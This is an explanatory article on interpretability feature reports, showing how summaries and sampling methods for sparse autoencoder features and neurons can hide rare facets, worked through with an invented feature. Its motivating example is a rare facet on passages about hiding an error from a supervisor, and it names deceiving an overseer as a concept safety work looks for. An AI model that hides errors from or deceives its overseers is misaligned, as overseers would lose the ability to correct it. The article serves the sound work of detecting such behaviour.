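# Reporting features that respond to several unrelated patterns

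## What a feature report is and what it can leave out

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers compute. One of its common products is the feature report, a short page about one small part of a network and the kinds of input that activate it. Researchers read these reports to learn how a model recognises a cat or completes a sentence, and to look for signs of deception or other unsafe behaviour. But one part of a network may respond to several unrelated things, and a short page may show only one of them.

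### Features, activations and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a single measurable unit inside a network that gives a number, called its activation, for each input. In an image model, the input is a picture; in a language model, it is a token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it. A feature fires when its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher states.

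The simplest feature is a neuron, one of the units that make up the network. A feature can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' activations that researchers read as one number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word "feature" for a structure that corresponds to a concept. The looser usage above lets researchers discuss a feature before they know what it stands for, or whether it stands for one thing at all.

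Many of the directions under study come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that researchers train on the internal state of the first. Call that state x, a long list of numbers. The SAE has a large dictionary of units, usually more than x has entries. In the standard version, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out, unit i has the activation

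aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where the weights wᵢ fix a direction and bᵢ shifts the point at which the unit starts to fire. The SAE then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the units that fired. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ: the squared error of the rebuilt state x̂, plus a penalty on total activation that keeps most units at zero for any given input. The hope is that each unit will come to stand for one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a very small language model.

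### What a report contains

Nobody can tell what concept a feature represents by reading its list of weights. As Zhang and colleagues point out, researchers instead interpret an SAE unit by looking for what the examples that activate it most strongly have in common. These top examples are therefore the core of most reports. For image models, a report often adds an image generated by adjusting pixels until the feature fires as strongly as possible. Reports also include a one-line label, often written by a language model, and a score for how well the label fits.

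One feature's page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from a collection of web text, about 3.1 million tokens in all. It lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely as the model's next output, such as "clean", and those it makes less likely.

Any of these items can leave something out. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention John.

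Even a neuron with a good automated description score can respond to several unrelated patterns. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into narrower subunits, gives three examples from a small Gemma 3 language model. The neuron that scored 0.64 responds to web styling and conversational prose, the one that scored 0.79 responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the one that scored 0.93 responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose.

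### One concept or several

A facet is one distinguishable kind of input that makes a feature fire. Having several facets is normal and often harmless. A feature is multifaceted when its facets are varied appearances of one concept. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an image model that fires for dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. Similarly, a unit for bell peppers would fire for both red and green ones.

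A report can also label a feature for a broad concept too narrowly, by showing examples of only one of the narrower concepts inside it. Zhang and colleagues found SAE units for Reuters and for CNN that fired mostly when a broader unit for news media also fired. A report that showed only CNN headlines would give the news-media unit too narrow a label, and a reader would wrongly expect it not to fire on Reuters. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports that an image network with little room will have one neuron for many kinds of car, and that with more room the neuron differentiates into specific cars. Features like these are also multifaceted, because their facets still share a concept.

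A feature is polysemantic when at least two of its facets share no concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter test for neurons, which requires that the activation be large for both concepts and that changing it alter the model's behaviour on both. Top examples cannot establish that a feature passes this test, because they show what makes it fire but not how its firing affects the model's behaviour.

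The line between multifaceted and polysemantic features depends on how finely one divides concepts. Chemistry, biology and software can be counted as three subjects or as one, technical writing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado mode"; the two words have little in common in meaning, but their spellings end the same way. The "John" neuron has unrelated inputs and a single output. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", the link is visible only to someone who watched it form.

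Zhang and colleagues formally define a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a given unit are also a set, so they form a concept, even if no language has a word for it. Whether the unit counts as polysemantic then depends on human vocabulary.

Bare counts of polysemantic features are hard to compare because they depend on what is treated as one thing. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent have not yet been explained. Cammarata concedes that the precise figures depend on choices such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. This is much less of a problem for a single report, because its writer can list the facets at a stated level of detail and leave open whether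 some deeper concept unites them.

### The case of unit 4e:55

The best-known polysemantic feature is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Olah and colleagues found that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They used generated images to reject the explanation that it detects a likeness between these things, such as a car's two headlights resembling a face's two eyes. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so a unit that measured an abstract likeness should produce images of that likeness alone. Work that pushed the generated images to differ from one another instead produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

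Units like this are a serious obstacle to tracing how a network works. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the company Goodfire, has since withdrawn this reading. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account, Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape. Fox faces, flames and the pointed fronts of cars raise its activation, and round things lower it. On this view, the whiskers and fur were an artefact of the training photographs, which include so many cats and dogs that image generation tends to produce animal parts whatever the unit detects.

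*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news digest, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Both were judging the essay as a whole rather than unit 55. As an explanation of that unit, a V shape fits cat faces and car fronts well and cat legs less obviously. Plain drawings of V shapes, without fur or chrome, would be a fair test. Olah and colleagues used similar synthetic images to check that other InceptionV1 units detect curves.

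A report that showed only cats would mislead under either reading. If the unit is polysemantic, the report omits one of the patterns the unit responds to. If the unit detects V shapes, the report gives the wrong concept, and showing the cars would have exposed the mistake.

### Why features mix patterns

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts. This works if each input contains few concepts, so that they rarely interfere with one another, and if the network can tolerate a little interference when they do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. In one network with ten concepts and five neurons, every neuron was polysemantic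 when each concept was present in only 5 to 8 percent of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare concepts are the natural candidates for sharing neurons. This is a problem for safety work because some of the concepts it is concerned with, such as deceiving an overseer, appear in text much less often than everyday topics like cooking.

Polysemanticity can have causes other than superposition, which Barez and colleagues stress is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises research by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough room to give every concept its own direction. Even in these networks, random starting weights can put several concepts on the same neuron, and training pressures that favour sparse activity can keep them there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP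 neurons*, expects superposition in the running total that a language model passes from layer to layer, but not in its neurons. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that grow offshoots, as in the "do it yourself" case. The writer of a report need not determine the cause, because the facets need to be shown in any case.

A feature's facets seldom appear together. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facets that don't appear together are, if anything, easier to miss, because no single example will reveal both.

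SAEs were an attempt to undo the mixing, and their units are often cleaner than neurons, but many still respond to several distinct concepts. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B on a task with unambiguous answers, the first letters of words. For each letter, they took the narrowest unit that fired on 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. The unit came close to matching the letter in only 5 percent of the SAE-letter pairs. Most of the units were too broad. One for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so its concept was closer to "the letter near the start". This is a milder fault than combining cats and cars, but the one-line label "words that begin with b" would still hide the unit's other responses.

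### An invented feature

Consider an invented feature in a language model that fires 100,000 times in 10 million tokens of text. Its firings fall into three facets, and a facet's share is the fraction of the firings that belong to it.

| Facet | Share | Firings | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 90% | 90,000 | 4 |
| Legal boilerplate | 9% | 9,000 | 8 |
| Passages about hiding an error from a supervisor | 1% | 1,000 | 5 |

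Within each facet, the activations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. This shape has some support from real models, since *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that a neuron's activations for a given concept often form roughly bell-shaped distributions. The paper also found minimal overlap between concepts, but in the invented feature, recipes and error-hiding overlap heavily. Their centres are only one standard deviation apart, and even around an activation of 5, the centre of the error-hiding facet, recipes outnumber error-hiding passages by about 55 to 1.

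The label "cooking recipes" would be right for nine firings in ten, but it would omit the facet that a safety reviewer most needs to know about, which is that the feature also fires on passages about hiding an error. In a sample as large as the one behind the Neuronpedia page, with the same mix of text, the feature would fire on roughly 315 of these passages, so they would be in the collected data but missing from the page.

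Reporting a feature therefore means finding its facets, showing examples of each, naming them, and stating what nobody checked. Olah and colleagues did the last of these well. After giving seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 units detect curves, they still allowed that the units might also respond to something else that was rare or activated them more weakly. The error-hiding facet fits that description, since it is rare and activates its feature more weakly than legal boilerplate does.

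## Average, strongest example or varied set: what each summary keeps

A page about the invented feature has room for perhaps 20 of its 100,000 firings and a label of a few words, so it has to summarize a large distribution briefly. Statisticians have long studied how to do this, and they have found that each summary is best for one particular way of counting errors, so none is best in general.

### The loss behind each average

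A loss function assigns a penalty to every possible error. Suppose someone must choose a single number x before seeing a random value Y from the distribution. The best x has the lowest average penalty over many draws. Under three common loss functions, the best x is a familiar summary of the distribution, a different one for each function.

- **Squared error, (x − Y)².** The best x is the mean. The average penalty equals the variance of Y plus (x − mean)², and the second term disappears only when x is the mean.
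- **Absolute error, |x − Y|.** The best x is the median, the value with half of the distribution on each side. If more than half of the values lie above x, moving x up slightly brings it closer to more values than it moves away from, so the average penalty falls.
- **All-or-nothing error: 0 for an exact hit, 1 for any miss.** The best x is the mode, the most probable value.

The all-or-nothing rule needs adjusting for continuous quantities such as activations, because every exact value has probability zero, so every guess misses. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives a rigorous version, which counts a guess as a hit if it falls within a distance c of the true value. The best guess is then the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability. The mode is the limit of that midpoint as c shrinks to zero, which is where the density, the curve showing how concentrated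 probability is around each value, is highest.

Some such workaround is unavoidable. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no loss function singles out the mode for every continuous density, even among densities with only one peak. An earlier proof by Heinrich, for a wider class of densities, relied on a peak that is very high but so narrow that it holds almost no probability. A random sample of any size may contain no draws from near such a peak.

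The mean, median and mode coincide when a distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Otherwise they can be far apart. Chacón (2018), in *The Modal Age of Statistics*, gives the example of 41,544 families in the Philippines in 2015. Their mean income was about 247,600 pesos, although more than 65 percent of them had less than 225,000. The median was about 164,100 and the mode about 106,200.

For the invented feature, the three summaries are close together. The mean activation is

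0.90 × 4 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 5 = 4.37,

the median is about 4.13 and the mode about 4.01. All three describe recipes. Among firings with an activation very close to 4.37, about 99 percent are recipes. If someone deleted all 1,000 error-hiding passages from the data, the mean would move from 4.37 to 4.36, so nobody could tell from the mean whether that facet exists.

### Distributions with several peaks

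Statisticians also use "mode" for any local peak of a density, and they call a distribution with several peaks multimodal. Carreira-Perpiñán (2011), in *Reconstruction of sequential data with density models*, argues that the mean is a harmful summary of such a distribution. One of the paper's test cases for filling in missing data is a robot arm. The angles of the arm's joints determine where its hand is, but several combinations of angles can put the hand in the same place. Given only the hand's position, the distribution of angles therefore has a peak at each workable combination. The mean lies between the peaks, at angles that may rarely or never occur, and an arm set to those angles would generally miss the target.

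Carreira-Perpiñán suggests that people keep using the mean because it is easy to calculate and minimises squared error, "as long as one is constrained to choose a single point". The paper proposes dropping that constraint and keeping all the modes, since each is a likely value. Drawing a random sample is another option, but according to the paper, a sample can miss low peaks that represent rare but legitimate answers. In the paper's experiments, sampling did worse than both the mean and the modes.

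Chacón shows the same problem in basketball data. The dataset gives the distance from the basket of 128,065 shots in the 2014–15 NBA season. The mean distance is 13.57 feet and the median is 13.70 feet, but players take relatively few shots from either distance. The estimated density has four modes, at 3.15, 19.62, 22.67 and 24.51 feet. The highest is at 24.51 feet, just beyond the three-point line at 23.75 feet. Reporting only that mode would give a distance from which players often shoot, but it would leave out the shots from right beside the basket, which are nearly as likely. Chacón regards the two middle modes as debatable because they depend more on how much one smooths the data.

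The mean of the invented feature doesn't fall into a gap like this, but only because recipes make up 90 percent of the firings, which keeps the mean among them. If recipes and legal boilerplate each made up half, the mean would be 6, where the density is about a quarter of its height at either peak. The mean can therefore be typical of no facet when facets are about equally common, and it reflects only the largest facet when one dominates. Readers are less likely to notice that the smaller facets are missing, because the examples near the mean look coherent.

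A summary that kept every mode of the activations would include the legal text but miss the error-hiding passages. The density has two peaks, one near 4 from the recipes and one near 8 from the legal text. Activations for the error-hiding passages centre on 5, on the slope of the much larger recipe peak, so they form no peak of their own. Chacón notes that the number of peaks need not match the number of underlying groups unless the groups are far enough apart. Finding facets therefore requires comparing the inputs as well as their activations.

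Comparing inputs requires a measure of distance between them. For texts, this could be the distance between the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent them. In *Robust Representation and Estimation of Barycenters and Modes of Probability Measures*, Mio and Needham (2025) explain how to define averages using only distances. The mean is the point with the lowest expected squared distance to the data, and the median is the point with the lowest expected distance. These definitions let us speak of an average text or image.

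The mean still has the same problem, though. Mio and Needham describe a distribution on a circle with two peaks, whose means are the north and south poles. When they drew samples of 100 points, the mean fell near the north pole for some samples and near the south pole for others, and larger samples did not fix this. They say such averages lie in "data deserts", away from where the probability is concentrated. Two researchers who averaged different samples of the same feature's inputs could likewise get very different "typical" inputs, neither of which resembled anything in the data.

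### Highest density regions

Another option is to report a region instead of a point. Forecasters often give an interval centred on the mean, but *Highest‐density forecast regions for nonlinear and non‐normal time series models* says this interval may be unsuitable when the density is lopsided or has several peaks, and proposes the highest density region instead. In 1996, the statistician Rob Hyndman described how to compute these regions, and the software package hdrcde implements the method.

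Otto and Kahle's *ggdensity* defines the highest density region. Let f be the density and 1 − α the probability the region should cover, say 95 percent. For any cut-off c, take all the points where f(x) ≥ c. Lowering c makes this set larger. The highest density region is the set for the largest c at which it holds at least 95 percent of the probability.

Otto and Kahle also prove that no smaller region holds as much probability. Any other region with the same probability has to leave out some points above the cut-off and replace them with points below it. Because the density is lower there, the replacements take up more space. O’Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability*, describes the region as a generalisation of the mode, since it includes the points of highest density first. The region can consist of separate pieces,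 so it can cover two peaks without covering the gap between them.

This makes it a much better summary of a multimodal distribution than the mean, but it can still omit a rare facet completely. Suppose that the invented feature's firings lie on a flat map, with similar texts close together. Each facet forms a round, normally distributed cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and the clouds are too far apart to overlap. In a cloud with share p, the density at distance r from the centre is

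(p / 2π) · e^(−r²/2),

and the fraction of the cloud that lies farther out than r is e^(−r²/2). Write the cut-off as c / 2π. The density falls to the cut-off where e^(−r²/2) = c / p, so the part of the cloud outside the region has probability p × (c / p) = c. Every cloud that reaches the cut-off therefore loses the same amount of probability, c, whatever its share. A cloud whose share is smaller than c lies entirely outside the region.

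For 95 percent coverage, c is 0.02. Recipes and legal text each lose 2 percent of all firings, and the error-hiding facet loses its whole 1 percent. The same calculation gives the following results for other levels of coverage.

| Coverage of the region | Recipes inside | Legal text inside | Error-hiding inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 98% | 78% | 0% |
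| 99% | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |

The error-hiding facet starts to appear only when coverage exceeds 97 percent. A region that covers 95 percent can entirely leave out any facet with a share below 5 percent. Whether it does depends on the facet's density as well as its share. If the error-hiding passages were near-copies of a single template, they would form a tiny, dense cloud, and the region might include them before most of the recipes. The region always includes at least part of any facet with a share above 5 percent.

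### How often and how strongly

Everything so far ranks inputs by how common they are. Most feature reports rank them by how strongly they activate the feature, which can give a completely different order. In the basketball data, this would be like listing the longest shots of the season, which would leave out both the shots from beside the basket and the ordinary three-pointers.

The invented feature responds most often to recipes, then legal text, then error-hiding. Its mean activation is highest on legal text, then error-hiding, then recipes. The error-hiding facet is first in neither ranking, so a summary that keeps only the top facet from either one will omit it.

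Averaging summarises the activating inputs with one central point, one blended image or one label meant to fit them all. Each firing counts equally, so the 90,000 recipes outweigh everything else. A small random sample has the same bias toward frequent patterns. If 1 percent of firings are error-hiding passages, the chance that 20 random firings include none is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

Max-selection summarises a feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly. The 20 strongest firings of the invented feature have activations of roughly 10.8 and above. A recipe's activation would have to be almost seven standard deviations above its facet's mean to get onto that list, and an error-hiding passage's almost six. All 20 will therefore be legal text, and a label based on them, such as "legal boilerplate", fits 9 percent of the firings. A longer list barely helps, because the first example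 that isn't legal text would typically appear around 3,000 places down.

Max-selection is still standard practice. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a feature-browsing tool that shows the examples with the highest activation by default, but also plots how often each level of activation occurs. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates explanations of features, ranks each feature's stored examples by maximum activation and keeps up to 12. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that methods for explaining neurons in image models concentrated on exceptionally high activations, roughly the top 0.5 percent. For the invented feature, the top 0.5 percent of firings would be 500 examples, all legal text.

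This habit exists because strong activations are often easier to interpret and each tends to matter more to the model's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured this difference in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set its neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how the model's accuracy and prediction error changed on each of a large set of test images. They then calculated what fraction of each neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most strongly.

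| Images included, strongest first | Average fraction of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 images (0.03%) | 0.258% |
| Top 100 images (0.2%) | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

The top 15 images have eight or nine times as much effect as 15 average images, but they account for only about a four-hundredth of the neuron's total effect. At least one established labelling method uses only these top images. Finding out what the neuron contributes to the model requires looking much further down the list.

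Weaker activations can also come from an unrelated pattern. One ResNet-50 neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A report based on its top images would describe it as a winter-sports neuron. Another neuron responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, so a label based on its top images would be too narrow but still about birds.

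Similar things happen in language models. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) describes a neuron that responds to words about both horse racing and motorbike racing. In a collection of real text, the phrase with the highest activation was only about horse racing. The researchers found the response to motorbikes when they generated an input by optimization. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.2-3B whose main subject is technology. The news stories most focused on technology, with core topics such as microprocessors, were near the middle of the neuron's activation range. Those near the top mixed technology with business, including subscription plans for wireless internet, and some near the bottom mixed it with sport.

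One remedy is to take examples from the whole range of activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the language models that wrote the feature descriptions received up to ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. For the invented feature, the top ten would be legal text and most of the other 20 would be recipes, so this method recovers the most common facet, which max-selection alone would miss. It does little to recover the error-hiding passages, because sampling by strength separates facets only if they differ in strength, and the activations of these passages overlap with those of the recipes. The chance that none of the 20 is an error-hiding passage is about 82 percent, almost exactly the same as for 20 random firings.

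### Varied sets and their missing weights

Diversity-seeking selection chooses or generates inputs that activate the feature but differ from one another, regardless of how often or how strongly each pattern activates it. For the invented feature, three examples could show a recipe, a contract clause and a passage about hiding an error. A facet with 1 percent of the firings then gets as much space in the summary as one with 90 percent, which is what a safety reviewer looking for rare behaviour needs.

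However, the examples don't show what share of the feature's firings each pattern accounts for. A second feature, with 90 percent of its firings on error-hiding and 1 percent on recipes, could produce the same three examples. A reviewer should be far more concerned about that feature, but couldn't tell the two apart. The reviewer also couldn't tell whether an example represented 1,000 firings or was a single oddity, included because it resembled nothing else.

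*Beyond point estimation* (Balocchi and Wade, 2025) addresses a similar problem in cluster analysis, which sorts data points into groups. Bayesian methods assign a probability to every possible grouping of the points, but researchers usually report only one grouping. In one example, the data came from two overlapping bell curves, and the probability was concentrated around either one big group or two groups of similar size. Of four standard methods for picking a single grouping, two gave one group, one gave four groups and one gave 59.

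Reporting more of the most probable groupings would not have helped. Balocchi and Wade show that the top 601 would be the single big group and 600 versions of it, each with one data point split off. Max-selection has the same weakness because it ranks items by a single score, so the items after the first can all be very similar to it.

Their own method looks for a few representative groupings that are, on average, as close as possible to all the probable groupings. It weights each representative by the total probability of the groupings nearest to it. In the example, it returned both the one-group and two-group answers, with their weights. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) extends the method and also reports how much variation remains around each representative. With only one representative, both methods reduce to an ordinary single estimate.

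A feature report can use the same format by putting a share next to each example: recipes 90 percent, legal text 9 percent, error-hiding 1 percent. The shares have to come from a representative sample of the firings, because the varied set doesn't show how common each pattern is. The examples also have to be chosen separately from the weighting. A method that minimises average distance, such as k-means clustering, reduces that average most by describing the common inputs in finer detail. With only three examples, it might use two on recipes, one for soups and one for cakes, and leave none for the error-hiding passages.

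The table below compares the three rules, with the claim that each one supports about the invented feature.

| Rule | What it keeps | What it hides | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The commonest facet, or a midpoint between facets of similar size | Rare facets, and whether there are several facets at all | "The centre of the firings lies among recipes." |
| Max-selection | The facet with the strongest firings | Weaker facets, even if they make up most of the firings | "The strongest firings are on legal boilerplate." |
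| Varied set | At least one example of every facet that the search found | The share of each facet, and any facet that the search missed | "The feature fires on at least recipes, legal boilerplate and passages about hiding an error." |

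## Collecting the inputs a feature responds to

A summary can include only the facets that appear in the collected examples. To collect examples, a researcher usually runs the model on a corpus of text or images and records each feature's activations. The researcher then picks a few dozen firings to read, or to give to a language model that writes the label. A facet is missed if the corpus contains no inputs of that kind or if the researcher happens to pick none of them.

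### Five ways to pick examples

The most common way to collect inputs is to take the k strongest firings. *Circuit Insights* (2025), a paper on labelling features, notes that earlier work found little benefit in showing the label-writing model more than five to ten of them. That may only be because the further examples come from the same facet as the first ten. The invented feature's top 1,000 firings have activations above about 9.2 and are almost certainly all legal text. One baseline method in *Circuit Insights* stores the top 1,000 firings and picks 15 at random, which would give this feature 15 varied pieces of legal text and no recipes.

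A pool defined as a top percentage grows with the number of firings, but the researcher has to say what it is a percentage of. The top 1 percent of the invented feature's firings is the same 1,000 pieces of legal text. The top 1 percent of all tokens includes every firing, because the feature fires on 1 percent of tokens. The top 10 percent of firings contains all three facets, with about 87 percent legal text, 12 percent recipes and 1 percent error-hiding passages, but 20 examples drawn from it would usually miss the last. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) keeps only the images that activate a neuron above a threshold, clusters them and has a model propose a concept for each cluster. This can separate facets that all produce strong firings, but for the invented feature, a threshold of 9 would only yield clusters of different kinds of legal text.

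Researchers can also take equal numbers of examples from each band of activation, such as the quarters described earlier. If every band holds the same number of firings, as quarters and tenths do, each firing is as likely to be selected as in a random sample. This is why sampling by quarters was no better than random sampling at finding the error-hiding passages. If the bands were instead of equal width, at 0–3, 3–6, 6–9 and 9–12, nearly half of the examples would be legal text.

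Neither kind of band isolates the error-hiding facet. The band from 4.5 to 5.5 is centred on that facet's mean, but the facet supplies only 383 of the about 22,200 firings there, or 1.7 percent. The facet's share is highest near 6.3, in the dip between recipes and legal text, where it is still under 5 percent.

A random sample of firings, in which each firing is equally likely to be chosen, is the simplest basis for estimating each pattern's share. Some researchers favour strong firings. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, combined ten top examples with five sampled using weights based on activation. For the invented feature, weights proportional to activation would raise legal text from 9 to about 16 percent of the draws, but error-hiding only from 1 to 1.1 percent.

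Finally, a researcher can pick text at random, whether or not the feature fires on it. This shows what the feature ignores, but it is a slow way to find facets. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random set of test passages is likely to contain neither, so it can't test any explanation of the feature. The error-hiding facet is equally rare, and a researcher would need about 30,000 random tokens for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fire at least once.

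| Way of picking | Typical 20 picks for the invented feature | Facets it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top k | 20 legal | Any facet with weaker firings, however common |
| Top 10 percent of firings, then random | 17 legal, 3 recipes | Weak facets, and rare ones |
| Equal numbers from each quarter of firings | 18 recipes, 2 legal | Rare facets, especially those that overlap in strength with common ones |
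| Random firings | 18 recipes, 2 legal | Rare facets |
| Random tokens | No firings at all, 82% of the time | Almost any facet, unless the sample is very large |

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared three of these methods on more than 500 SAE features. A language model wrote a short label for each feature from its strongest firings, from random firings, or from an equal number of firings in each tenth of the activations. A second model then used the label to predict which passages would activate the feature. Labels from the strongest firings were better for ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature, but less accurate on its weaker firings. Sampling at random and sampling by tenths gave very similar scores, as expected if both give every firing the same chance of selection.

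For one feature, the label based on the top examples described a buffer, something that separates or protects. The label based on a wider sample added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Predictions from the wider label were 93 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the narrower label and 50 percent for guessing.

But a wider sample can also make a label worse. For another feature, a label based on the top examples was about food and leftovers and was 89 percent accurate. A label based on random examples of the same feature was a vague one about prepositions, articles and words for possession, and its accuracy of 54 percent was barely better than guessing. The instructions may be part of the cause. They ruled out listing possible interpretations, so a model that saw several patterns had to find one phrase to cover them all.

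### How many firings are enough

Suppose a facet has share p, and a researcher draws n firings independently at random. Each draw misses the facet with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For the error-hiding facet, p is 0.01, which gives the 82 percent chance mentioned earlier of missing it in 20 firings. Bringing that chance below 5 percent takes 299 firings.

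The same formula gives a limit on what a researcher may have missed. Suppose none of n firings is of a certain kind. If that kind had share p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so we can reject any p that makes the probability less than 5 percent. The largest share that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

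Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random firings examined | Chance of missing a 1% facet | 95% upper bound on the share of a kind never seen | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 40 | 67% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Twenty random firings are therefore too few to rule out another facet that accounts for 13 percent of firings. The bound doesn't apply to the top 20 firings, because they are not a random sample.

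The bound also requires the researcher to fix the list of facets before drawing the sample. If the list comes from the same firings, none of them can fall outside it. The researcher can avoid this by writing the list from one sample and checking it against a fresh one. If all 299 new firings fit the list, the researcher can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the feature's firings fall outside it.

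In practice, 299 firings is a minimum. A single odd passage is easy to dismiss as a fluke, and researchers need about 630 firings for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least three error-hiding passages. If a feature had five separate facets, each accounting for 1 percent of its firings, a sample of 299 would miss at least one of them about 22 percent of the time. One long contract can also set off a feature dozens of times, so researchers should draw firings from different documents where they can.

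Cost is a weak reason to stop at 20 examples. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features from 40 examples each would cost $200. If the cost scaled with the number of examples, using 299 per feature would cost about $1,500.

### Good–Turing estimation

The rule of three gives a worst case. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a best guess at the combined share of everything not yet seen. The researcher sorts n random firings into kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are f₁ of these, the estimated unseen share is

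f₁ / n.

This is because a firing's kind is missing from the rest of the sample only if that kind occurred once. If we removed each firing in turn, a fraction f₁ / n of them would be new to the rest of the sample, and the next firing should be new about as often.

The method works best when a feature has very many rare facets. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found neurons like this in the early layers of language models, each firing on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. If 200 firings of such a neuron included 60 phrases that occurred once each, the method would estimate that 30 percent of its firings are on phrases missing from the sample. A report that lists the phrases found so far should give that figure too.

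The estimate is much less useful when a feature has only three facets. A sample of 100 firings of the invented feature has a 37 percent chance of containing no error-hiding passages. The estimate is then almost always zero, although 1 percent of the feature's firings belong to the facet missing from the sample. The sample also has a 37 percent chance of containing exactly one such passage, and the estimate is then 1 percent although no facet is missing. Both estimates are wrong, although the method is right on average over many samples.

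Good–Turing estimation assumes that the draws are random and independent. Copies of the same passage break this assumption and make the estimate of the unseen share too low, because kinds that would have occurred once occur twice. The estimate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the firings into kinds. Splitting recipes into soups, cakes and sauces creates more kinds that occur once and raises the estimate. The estimate applies only to the corpus that supplied the firings. If that corpus contains no passages about hiding an error, neither this method nor the rule of three can indicate that the researcher has missed that facet.

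### The choice of corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic demonstration that the pattern a neuron appears to respond to depends on the corpus. The researchers ran BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora and read the ten sentences in each corpus that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were historical statements that began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across the corpora, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

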